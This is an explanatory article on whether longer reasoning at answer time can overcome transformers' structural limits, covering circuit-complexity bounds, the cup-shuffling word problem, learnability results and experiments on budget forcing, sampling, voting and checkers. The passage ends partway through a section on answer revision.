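# Can more thinking time overcome the structural limits of language models, or is a new architecture needed?

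## What is test-time compute, and what would count as a structural limit?

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses while it answers, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Since late 2024, AI companies have offered models that can use a great deal of it, mostly by writing out long reasoning before they answer. These models do much better than earlier ones on hard problems in mathematics and programming, but they still make some mistakes that seem odd given those successes, such as losing track of a fact they need halfway through a task. Researchers disagree about whether more thinking time will eliminate such mistakes. Some of these mistakes may result from the models' design, in which case fixing them would require a different design or help from other software.

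### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates the probability that each token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 comes next. The surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "she" can take in information from the name it refers to. Position i receives the sum of a_ij · v_j over all positions j up to and including i, where v_j is the information available at position j. The shares a_ij are positive and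 add up to 1, and the layer recalculates them for each text. The layer then transforms each position's vector separately. After the top layer, the model computes the probabilities for the next token. One run through the stack is called a pass, and it produces one token.

Each layer's computation depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional practice as "train-then-infer", in which developers optimize a model, freeze it, and run it without further changes. The frozen model can distinguish one conversation from another only by the text it is given. That text has to fit in the context window, which is the number of tokens the model can attend to at once. In some models, the window is a million tokens long.

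This design limits the computation behind each token. Each weight in use requires about one multiplication and one addition, so a model that uses 100 billion weights per token performs roughly 200 billion operations on it, plus operations for attention that increase with the length of the text. The amount doesn't depend on the difficulty of the question, so a model that must say immediately whether a 200-digit number is prime does about as much computation for its answer as for the next word of a nursery rhyme. The number of steps that can build on one another is also limited, because each layer runs once per pass. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 96 layers. Theorists have formally worked out what a fixed stack of layers cannot do in one pass.

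A model can get around the bound by writing a chain of thought. To answer 47 × 86 straight away, it has to produce the first digits of 4,042 in one pass. With a chain of thought, it can write 47 × 80 = 3,760, then 47 × 6 = 282, and then add the two. Each pass handles an easy piece, and the result becomes part of the input to later passes.

Writing out tokens lets a model do more computation in sequence. A layer working on the newest token can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but nothing from its own level or above. The top layer's output can therefore reach the bottom layer only through a written token. By feeding each token back in, a 96-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 96,000 layers of computation in sequence. However, a choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector at the top layer holds thousands of numbers. Some researchers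 want to do the extra computation in the vectors instead of in words, an approach called latent reasoning.

### Reasoning models and two ways to spend more

Any language model can write out steps if a user asks for them, but a reasoning model has been specially trained to do so. Developers first train it to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text (pre-training). They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make sequences of steps like the successful ones more likely. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, made the method famous.

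Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curve, which is easy to confuse with the one for thinking time. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive told Dwarkesh Patel that scores on mathematics contests rise log-linearly with the length of this training, meaning that each doubling adds about the same number of points. A test-time curve instead shows how one finished model's scores change with the amount of computation it uses per question.

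There are two main ways to vary test-time compute. Sequential scaling uses the computation for one longer line of reasoning, in which later steps can use or correct earlier ones. Parallel scaling uses it for many separate attempts, then chooses among them by taking the most common answer or having a checker score each one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 10% and 20 attempts, that comes to 88%. The method for choosing an answer still has to pick the right one from among the wrong ones, and if p is zero, more attempts won't help.

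Niu and colleagues also count tool use and outside checkers as test-time scaling. That suits a survey of everything that can happen after training, but it obscures what a model's own layers can do. If a model gets a sum right by running a calculator program, the correct answer shows that it can select a calculator when one is needed, but not that its layers can do the addition.

It is also unclear whether the written chain counts as reasoning. Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told Live Science that it is only next-token prediction "dressed up as a chain of thought" (*'Not how you build a digital mind'*). In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus describes feeling whiplash because researchers were publishing credible critiques of these models at about the time the models reached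 gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The label probably doesn't matter much for determining which failures go away with more computation, since a chain that reliably leads to right answers removes the failure whether or not it counts as reasoning.

### Three claims behind one phrase

Strictly speaking, a structural limit is a failure that a model's design causes and that neither more training nor more thinking of the same kind would fix. People use the phrase for at least three different claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

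One kind of structural limit concerns expressivity, meaning that no setting of the weights would let the model compute the answer. A proof can settle whether such a limit exists, at least for an idealized model and problems of unbounded size. The proof has to specify what the model is allowed to do, because a model that cannot do a task in one pass may be able to do it by writing intermediate steps. A proof that a task is impossible in one pass therefore does not show that it is impossible for a reasoning model.

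Another is about learnability. Suitable weights exist, but training doesn't find them, or it finds weights that work on short examples and fail on longer ones. The evidence has to come mostly from experiments, and it dates quickly because a failed experiment shows only that a particular way of training a particular model did not work. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recalls that three years earlier AI struggled with elementary school arithmetic. It would have been wrong to call that failure structural. A learnability failure starts to look structural if it persists across model sizes, training methods and amounts of thinking. The case becomes much stronger if changing only the architecture then makes the failure disappear.

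The review of reasoning failures that prompted the Live Science article, published in February 2026, makes a claim mainly of this kind. Its co-author Peiyang Song, of Caltech, told Live Science that scaling alone is "unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures". This forecast about a trend is much weaker than the claim that transformers cannot reason.

The last claim is about retention. A model can work out a difficult problem today and be no better at it tomorrow, because its weights have not changed. Longer thinking alone does not fix this. Niu and colleagues distinguish test-time scaling, which typically leaves no lasting change once the answer is finished, from test-time learning, which updates something that persists, such as the weights or an external memory.

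Patel told Amodei that his human video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. Language models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, he said, but he has no ongoing way to help them improve. Amodei answered that a model can learn a good deal inside its context window, where a million tokens may amount to days or weeks of human reading, and that a coding agent learns what it needs by reading the code. Patel replied that code is a special case, because a codebase already serves as a written memory and most jobs have nothing like it.

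Of the three claims, the one about retention is the easiest to establish, because developers freeze the weights on purpose. People dispute how much this limit matters, because context windows can get longer and a scaffold (the software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools) can save notes to a file.

### The remedies on offer

Letting the model write more tokens is the easiest remedy to try because it needs no new model. It directly addresses the limit on how much computation the model can do in a single pass.

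A second approach connects the model to a symbolic system, meaning a program that follows exact rules, such as a code interpreter, a planner or a proof checker. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, proposed an early version called LLM-Modulo in February 2024. According to Shaastra, a magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the language model generates possible answers, and an outside verifier checks them and flags the wrong ones for the model. The method can guarantee only what the verifier can check.

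Changing the architecture is the most expensive option. Looped models apply the same layers several times before producing each token, so they can compute for longer without generating extra tokens. Other designs carry a running state from token to token or update a memory as they run. The most radical proposals replace next-word prediction as the basis of the system.

These approaches can be combined. A reasoning model can write a program, run it and then think about the output, and a looped model could do the same. Showing that tools fix a failure therefore doesn't prove that the architecture was adequate, and a better architecture might still need the tools.

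### Who holds which view

Amodei is the most prominent of those who don't expect AI progress to hit a wall. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he dismissed the recurring talk of a wall and described "a smooth, unyielding increase" in what AI can do. A month later he told Patel that pre-training, reinforcement learning and learning within the context window "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he said he did not know for sure. By September 2026 he was reporting in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and he wanted companies to slow down. He runs a company that sells these models, which is a reason for some caution about his forecasts. He also isn't committed to the transformer, since his definition of powerful AI allows for a different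 architecture.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, holds nearly the opposite view. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him saying in May 2025 that human-level AI will not come "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he repeated the point in an April 2026 lecture and called the industry's bet on reaching human level this way "complete BS". He has argued that small errors compound as a model writes, but at Brown he objected that language models cannot predict what their actions will do. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models, which predict the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* explains that the design he favors, JEPA, learns an abstract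 representation of video and makes its predictions in that representation, leaving out unpredictable detail.

Others want something new for different reasons. Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026, and in an interview covered by The Decoder he said all the major labs were optimizing the same transformer technology. His new lab, Core Automation, is working on learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, and on architectures meant to scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, suggested on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in November 2025 that the design may be keeping the field stuck. Nanni told Live Science that "we've basically found the limits of transformers". Song said language models are clearly part of the picture, but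 human-level reasoning may also require new architectures, better world models and closer ties to structured reasoning.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the problem is that language models don't retain what they learn. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

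Kambhampati and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus want to combine language models with symbolic systems. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) aims to explain where models such as o1 and R1 get their power, what their limitations are, and what people misunderstand about them. Marcus believes that events have already proved him right. In his April 2026 essay *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he examined leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found a 3,167-line component full of ordinary if-then rules, with 486 branch points. He concluded that Claude Code succeeds because it is "neurosymbolic", and that it improved for this reason rather than because of scaling. He regards this as only a starting point, with explicit knowledge, reasoning and world models still to come.

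The leaked code shows that conventional programming surrounds the model, but not how much that programming contributes to performance. Amodei, discussing the same product with Patel, presented progress in coding as part of a general improvement in models' abilities. Running one model on the same tasks with and without the surrounding program would be better evidence of the program's contribution than the line count.

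## What can a transformer not compute in one pass, and what do extra tokens add?

Complexity theorists study what a transformer cannot compute in one pass by comparing it with a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates through which signals travel in one direction. Both have a fixed layout and finish after a fixed number of stages. Since the early 1980s, researchers have been proving that certain kinds of circuit cannot compute certain functions. If a transformer can be rewritten as one of these circuits, it cannot compute those functions either.

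### Transformers as shallow circuits

Theorists call the relevant class of problems TC0. A problem is in TC0 if a family of circuits solves it, with one circuit for each input length n. The gates are NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Every gate except NOT can take any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow as a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, but the depth, which is the length of the longest path from input to output, cannot grow with n. A longer input therefore allows a wider circuit but no more consecutive steps.

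TC0 includes many problems, such as multiplying two long integers and sorting a list. So if a model gets a long multiplication wrong when it answers immediately, the TC0 bound is not the reason.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains the argument that transformers are inside TC0. For each operation in a layer, one builds a small circuit that does the same thing. Most operations involve a few short numbers, so their circuits are easy to build. Attention is harder because it averages information from up to n positions, and adding n numbers in constant depth takes majority gates. Each circuit has constant depth and the number of layers is constant, so the connected circuit also has constant depth.

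The proof assumes logarithmic precision, meaning that the number of bits in each number inside the network is proportional to log n. A million-token text gets about twice as many bits per number as a thousand-token text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, justify this choice by arguing that it is just enough precision to represent a position in the text and to sum values across positions. Real models use 16 or 32 bits per number regardless of text length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer with a constant number of bits falls into a weaker class, AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. No AC0 circuit family can tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.

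### Following five cups

Constant depth seems to rule out tasks like tracking the cups in a shell game. Suppose five cups start in the order ABCDE, and a list gives pairs of positions to swap. Swapping positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE. Swapping 2 and 5 then gives BECDA, and swapping 1 and 4 gives DECBA. The task is to state the order after n swaps.

Mathematicians call the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects the group S5. The formal version of the game is the word problem for S5, which is to decide whether carrying out a given list of rearrangements returns everything to its starting place. Any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps, so the game with swaps is essentially as hard as the formal problem.

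Following the list from start to finish takes n steps, but a parallel method is much faster. One worker combines swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while another combines swaps 3 and 4, and so on down the list. They then combine the results in pairs until one rearrangement is left. A list of 1,000 swaps takes ten rounds, and a list of a million takes 20. Since log n rounds are enough, the game is in a class called NC1, where the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. To fit into TC0, a method would have to use a fixed number of rounds, however long the list is.

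Some similar games have such a shortcut. With two cups, you can count the swaps and check whether the total is odd. Counting works because the order of the swaps makes no difference. With three or more cups, the order matters. Starting from ABC, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives BCA, while doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. For three or four cups, a cleverer shortcut breaks the problem into a few rounds of counting, but nobody has found a shortcut for five.

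In 1986 David Barrington proved that rearrangements of five cups can imitate any circuit in NC1, which is a strong reason to doubt that a constant-depth method for following them exists. Suppose that a rearrangement P happens only if one condition is true, and Q only if another is, and that you perform P, then Q, then undo P, then undo Q. If either condition is false, the remaining moves cancel and the cups end where they began. If both are true, the cups end up out of place, because P and Q give different results in different orders, so the four moves compute an AND. With five cups, the resulting rearrangement can be used as P or Q in another round, and this can be repeated to any depth. With four or fewer, repeating it eventually always returns the cups to where they began. Each level of the circuit makes the list of moves at most four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes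 a list of polynomial length. A constant-depth method for following five cups would therefore give a constant-depth method for everything in NC1, and most theorists don't believe that one exists.

A chain of thought makes the game easy. The model writes down the current order after each swap, so each pass needs only the latest order and the next swap. With 120 orders and ten possible swaps, a table of 1,200 entries covers every case.

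The hard part is fetching the right swap. For its 37th written token, the model has to retrieve the 37th swap, but attention computes averages, so it readily produces a fraction such as 1/37 rather than 37 itself. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call a layer-norm hash, which turns a number x into the vector (x, 1, −x, −1) and scales it to length 1. Dividing both x and 1 by the same quantity leaves the vector's direction unchanged, so positions stored with different denominators still give the same vector. The inner product of two such vectors is 1 only if the two numbers are equal, so attention can use it to pick out the 37th swap alone.

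Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the game. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was about 20% in most settings, no better than guessing a number from one to five. With a chain, even shallow networks did well. The chain also gives the model more to learn from, since every training example then includes all the intermediate orders. To test whether this explained the improvement, they trained other models to predict the intermediate orders without being able to read them back. Those models failed too, so the improvement came from reading the steps back.

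The written tokens also have to carry information to help. In a 2022 experiment that Li and colleagues discuss, Jason Wei and colleagues had a model write a row of dots in place of reasoning, and the model did no better than when it answered directly.

### How much each length of chain adds

The benefit depends on how the length of the chain grows with the length n of the input.

| Length of chain | What a transformer can compute | The five-cup game | Source |
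|---|---|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC0 | Out of reach if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| About log n tokens | Still only problems in TC0 | Out of reach if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Li and colleagues |
| About n tokens | All regular languages, and anything a Turing machine does in about n steps | Solved in n + 1 tokens | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Polynomially many tokens | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Solved | Merrill and Sabharwal |
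| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute | Solved | Kolaitis and Sengupta |

A logarithmic chain has only about ten tokens for 1,000 swaps. It adds no computational power because a wide circuit can evaluate every possible chain in parallel. If each token is one of two symbols, a chain of ten has 1,024 possible contents. The circuit can include a copy of itself for each, check which chain the model would have written, and output the answer from that copy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would need 10^50 copies, which is impractical but still counts as polynomial in n. Merrill and Sabharwal had earlier proved a slightly looser bound for chains of this length, and could not name a concrete reasoning problem that such a chain would help solve.

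The regular languages in the third row are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize while reading from left to right. The cup game needs 120 states. Tracking who holds an object in a story is a similar task if the number of people and objects is fixed.

Li and colleagues proved the result for polynomial chains differently, by showing that a chain of T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates. Each token records the output of one gate. Attention fetches the two values that the next gate needs, and the rest of the layer computes that gate's output. But their theorem allows a different network for each input length, and the network's position encoding stores the instructions for the circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal's version uses one network for all lengths, which is closer to how people use language models.

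As the fourth row shows, a transformer with a polynomial chain can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, so any problem it can't solve with such a chain is also one that an ordinary computer can't solve in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method for such problems that is much faster than trying every group. Such problems may well limit what language models can do, but it would be odd to attribute that limit to the transformer.

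### Using the chain as a memory

The last two rows of the table rest on a simulation of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. The machine has a finite set of internal states and a tape divided into cells. At each step it reads the symbol in the cell under its head. Fixed rules determine which symbol it writes there, which state it enters and whether the head moves left or right. In principle, such a machine can run any algorithm.

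A transformer can only add to the end of its chain of thought, so it can't overwrite earlier tokens the way a Turing machine overwrites cells on its tape. Merrill and Sabharwal instead have each token record what changed in one step of the machine: the state entered, the symbol written and the direction of the move. From these records, the transformer reconstructs the one cell it needs at each step without storing the whole tape.

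The transformer first works out where the Turing machine's head is. Each earlier token contains a move, which counts as +1 or −1, and the sum of these moves is the current position. Attention can add them up because it averages over all the earlier tokens. The transformer then looks for the last time the head was in that position. It uses the layer-norm hash to find every earlier step with a matching position, and a small penalty that is smaller for later steps makes it select the most recent one. Finally, it reads which symbol the machine wrote at that step. If the head has never been there, the cell is blank unless it held part of the original input, which the transformer looks up separately.

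Suppose the machine starts at cell 0, writes X and moves right, writes Y and moves right, then writes Z and moves left. The moves add up to +1, so the head is at cell 1. It visited that cell only once before, at the second step, when it wrote Y, so the current symbol is Y. The transformer looks up Y and the current state in its table and writes the next token.

The simulation takes one token per step, so a computation of t steps needs a chain of about t tokens, plus the tokens for the output. The model must be able to attend to the whole chain, because the symbol it needs might be in the first token.

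### How firm is the one-pass limit?

The claim that the cup game needs a chain depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that theorists haven't even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. Since their survey came out in August 2026, AI systems have settled several famous questions in complexity theory, but apparently not whether TC0 and NC1 differ. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of the titles mentions separating TC0 from a larger class. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, but this doesn't separate TC0 from NC1. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, it is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, about circuits that add and multiply.

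Another result from the same autumn is a reason for caution about conjectures. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) mentions that the two companies had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain search problems must take. He says this lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, some constant-depth method could follow the cups, though it might need an extremely wide network. The results about what chains make possible would still hold, because they don't depend on any conjecture.

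For transformers with a constant number of bits, the limit can be proved without a conjecture. The formal version of the game allows entries that leave every cup where it is, so any string of ones and zeros can be read as a list of moves in which each one means "swap the first two cups" and each zero means "do nothing". The final order of the cups then shows whether the string contains an odd number of ones. No AC0 circuit family can work that out for long strings, and Li and colleagues showed that these transformers stay within AC0 unless they write a chain that grows faster than log n. Real models have a constant number of bits, so this is arguably the more relevant theorem.

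Still, these results all describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and real inputs are finite. Combining a million swaps in pairs takes 20 rounds, which GPT-3's 96 layers could in principle handle at four layers per round. So TC0 is a poor explanation if a large model answering immediately loses track of the cups after 50 swaps. More likely, the model never learned the parallel method. The theorems are a better guide to the shallow networks in Li and colleagues' experiments, which had too few layers.

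The positive results also rely on idealized transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses a form of attention that splits its weight equally among the best matches and ignores everything else, whereas real attention gives every position some weight. Their network cannot attend to the token it is currently processing, and it uses a slightly generalized version of the usual normalization step. Later work has narrowed the gap with real transformers. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine. Like any computer with fixed memory, a model with a fixed context window cannot run an unlimited simulation.

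The length of the chain is a more practical worry. Some problems can't be solved with a short chain, whatever steps it contains. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that in 2025 Alireza Bavandpour and colleagues worked out minimum chain lengths for various natural algorithmic problems, for transformers with an idealized form of attention. A more general minimum follows from Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems. If a transformer reads n tokens and writes t more, an ordinary computer can simulate it in roughly n² + t² steps, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. So if a computer needs about n^10 steps to solve a problem, the chain must have at least about n^5 tokens, which is on the order of ten billion for an input of 100 tokens.

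Even fairly ordinary problems can require a long chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for deciding whether one point in a network of one-way streets can be reached from another uses a chain that grows with n², where n is the length of the network's description in tokens. For a 1,000-token description, the chain could run to around a million tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window. They suspect that a shorter chain might work.

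### Does training find these methods?

Everything so far concerns expressivity, which is whether any setting of the weights would let a transformer do the computation. Merrill and Sabharwal say their constructions don't imply that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps well. The experiments by Li and colleagues are only weak evidence that it can, because they wrote the correct chains themselves, trained on an effectively endless supply of examples, and trained a separate model for each list length.

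Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, went further and proved that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights a little at a time to reduce errors, can train a one-layer transformer to solve certain problems step by step. The problems are chains of small equations such as b = +a, c = −b, in which each line changes the value from an earlier one, and they include versions as hard as the cup game. By their account, this is the first such guarantee for problems thought to lie outside TC0.

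Huang and colleagues also asked whether a model trained on short problems can handle longer ones. The answer depends on the structure of the task. In some tasks, exactly one action leads from any given state to any other. On a dial with six positions, for example, only a turn of three leads from position 1 to position 4. After training on short problems of this kind, the model can handle much longer ones. In other tasks, the model tracks one item through a series of rearrangements, like a ball under one of several shuffled cups, and many different rearrangements can move the item between the same two positions. With five cups, 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements take the ball from position 1 to position 3. Here the model can handle only problems longer by a constant factor than those it trained on. They attribute the difference to attention, which focuses sharply on the right line of the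 problem in the first kind of task but partly leaks to distracting lines in the second.

The shell game seems to belong to the favorable case if the model writes down the full order of the cups at each step, but not if it writes down only where the ball is. With the full order, exactly one rearrangement leads from any order to any other. Writing more at each step might therefore help a model cope with longer games. This is an extrapolation from the theorem, since the paper's main experiment for the favorable case used a six-position cycle.

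In the unfavorable case, a model can still learn to handle longer problems by repeatedly solving problems somewhat longer than those it trained on, then training on its own solutions. Huang and colleagues proved that each round doubles the length it can handle, so ten rounds multiply it by about 1,000. In their experiments, the model matched the favorable case after several rounds.

It isn't clear how much of this carries over to reasoning models. The proofs cover a one-layer transformer learning an artificial language from initial training data that contain correct chains. Reasoning models have many layers, and during reinforcement learning they often have to discover useful steps when only the final answer is graded. Merrill and Sabharwal listed reinforcement learning as a topic for future theory, and Huang and colleagues' theorems don't cover it. Those theorems do show that there is no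 general barrier to learning sequential procedures by gradient descent, and that how far a learned procedure generalizes can depend on details as small as what the model writes down.

### Which objections survive

Given the usual conjectures, a transformer's fixed number of layers prevents it from carrying out truly sequential reasoning in a single pass on long enough inputs. Critics sometimes apply this limit to transformers in general, but it doesn't hold for a model that can write and reread its own steps. If the chain of steps may be as long as necessary, such a model is also Turing-complete, meaning that it can run every algorithm.

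The objection still applies to anything the model must work out between one token and the next. Each step in the chain must be simple enough for one pass, and a model that skips steps to save tokens hits the one-pass limit again. This is one reason researchers are interested in looped models, which gain depth by repeating their layers. The most common state-space models have a similar one-pass limit, even though they carry a running state from token to token.

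Thinking in tokens is also very inefficient for simple tasks. At 200 billion operations per token, a model with 100 billion weights in use would need at least 200 trillion operations to follow 1,000 swaps, even if it wrote each order as a single token. A short computer program could do it with 1,000 table lookups. The theorems also assume that the model performs every step correctly. If it miswrites one order and doesn't correct it, every later step starts from the wrong arrangement.

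## How much does longer thinking improve results, and where do the gains flatten?

Theorems can show what a long chain of thought makes possible, but finding out how much a particular model gains from one requires experiments. In these experiments, performance often rises quickly with more test-time computation and then levels off. Where it levels off depends on how the model uses the extra computation and whether there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

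### Early results

In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues tested whether extra computation at answering time could substitute for a larger model. They compared a smaller and a larger model from the same family at equal computation, mainly on mathematics. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller model could match a much larger one on problems it already solved some of the time.

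In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to reproduce o1's behavior. They chose 1,000 hard questions, had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning on each, and trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the results. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. They then controlled the length of the model's thinking with budget forcing. When the model is about to write the marker that ends its reasoning, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait". In their example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", then rereads the word after the "Wait" and counts three.

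Budget forcing raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a contest for strong American high school students, from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. On a set of 500 problems, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.0%. AIME accuracy levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into a loop. Training on Gemini's reasoning helped far more than the forcing, raising the original Qwen model's AIME accuracy from 26.7% to 50%.

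Muennighoff and colleagues also let the original Qwen model vote over as many as 64 answers, and it still did worse than s1. They took this as support for their hunch that sequential scaling works better than parallel scaling. But the two models were trained differently, so the comparison can't separate the effect of longer chains from that of the 1,000 examples.

Adding the word "Wait" does not by itself improve accuracy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted it whenever a small base model, one with only pre-training, wrote a section header right after a formula. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems fell from 10% to 4.5%. Those insertions interrupted solutions that may have been going well, whereas budget forcing acted only when the model was about to stop. The s1 model had also been trained on a thousand long chains of reasoning, so it had probably learned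 something useful to do after a pause.

### Why sampling needs a way to recognize the right answer

Instead of lengthening the chain, researchers can ask the model the same question many times. Coverage, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, averaged over all the problems in a benchmark. For each problem, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k, as given earlier.

Benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, which makes their curves flatten early. Suppose a model solves half the problems 50% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time. Its average accuracy is about 25%, for which the formula predicts 94% coverage after ten attempts. True coverage is about 50%, because ten attempts solve nearly all of the easy half and almost none of the hard half. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that using average accuracy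 this way overestimates coverage whenever problems differ in difficulty.

They also worked out how to train a model when you know you will sample from it repeatedly. A smaller model is weaker per attempt but allows more attempts for the same money. Across more than 100 models, all with fewer than a billion weights, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per weight. But they scored the models by coverage, so the advice assumes that someone can find the right answer among the attempts.

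That assumption often fails. Suppose a model gives the right answer to some question 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. After 100 attempts, the right answer is almost certainly somewhere in the pile. A majority vote will nearly always pick the wrong one, though, and more attempts only make this more certain. Voting works well if the right answer is the most common one, even if it comes up only 20% of the time, but then it settles on that answer fairly soon and further votes add nothing. (Voting on each small step of a task, instead of on whole answers, is a different proposition.)

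A checker does better, but its mistakes limit the gain. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones, and the model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. Out of 10,000 attempts, the checker accepts the 100 right answers and about 495 wrong ones. An answer picked at random from those accepted is right about 17% of the time, and making a million attempts doesn't raise that percentage. Only a checker that never accepts a wrong answer can turn all of the coverage into accuracy.

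### Long chains against many short ones

For some problems, no practical number of short chains of thought can match a long one. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied a task similar to solving a maze. The model reads a list of connections between numbered points, which form two separate networks of the same shape. It then gets a starting point and two possible destinations, one in each network, and has to name the one reachable from the start.

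They proved that a transformer can solve this task with one chain whose length grows polynomially with the number of points, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than a coin flip. The proof assumes that TC0 does not contain every problem solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory, a conjecture much like the one behind the cup game. A transformer with constant-length chains stays inside TC0, and taking a vote keeps it there because voting adds only counting.

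In a simplified model for longer chains, each step looks up the neighbors of one point in a network. In the hardest networks studied, the route runs through a series of junctions. Two paths lead from each junction to the next, one twice as long as the other, and nothing at the junction shows which is shorter.

Suppose there are ten junctions and each chain is just long enough for the shortest route. A chain reaches the end only if it picks the short path every time, which happens at most once in 1,024 tries. Every other chain has to guess between the two destinations. The few successful chains shift the vote so little that it takes roughly 200,000 chains for the vote to be right two times out of three. Their theorem guarantees that one chain four times as long succeeds at least 99% of the time. With 20 junctions, fewer than one short chain in a million reaches the end, but a single chain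 four times as long is still enough. The number of short chains needed to match one long chain can therefore grow exponentially with the number of junctions.

Mirtaheri and colleagues then trained small transformers on such networks and tested an open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. For both, there was a range of chain lengths in which making the chains slightly shorter meant that many more were needed to compensate. When they trained transformers on the task with reinforcement learning, the chains gradually grew longer, although no one had asked for longer ones.

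This shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are. A chain four times as long probably helps little with a factual question. The theorem about junctions also depends on the one-lookup-per-step model, which is supported by heuristic arguments rather than a proof. Long chains also take more compute per token.

### Why revising an answer stops helping

In the maze task, each further step of a chain adds a fact that the model had not yet looked up. Many sequential methods instead ask a model to reread a finished answer and improve it. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati et al., 2026) studies why the answers often stop improving.

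The study tested three methods. Self-refine has the model criticize its answer and then rewrite it. Reasoning cache has the model summarize its work so far and answer again from the summary. Recursive self-aggregation keeps 12 answers at a time and has the model write each new one after seeing a few of the old ones, chosen at random. The study ran each method with three open models on three sets of math problems and games, for 27 combinations.

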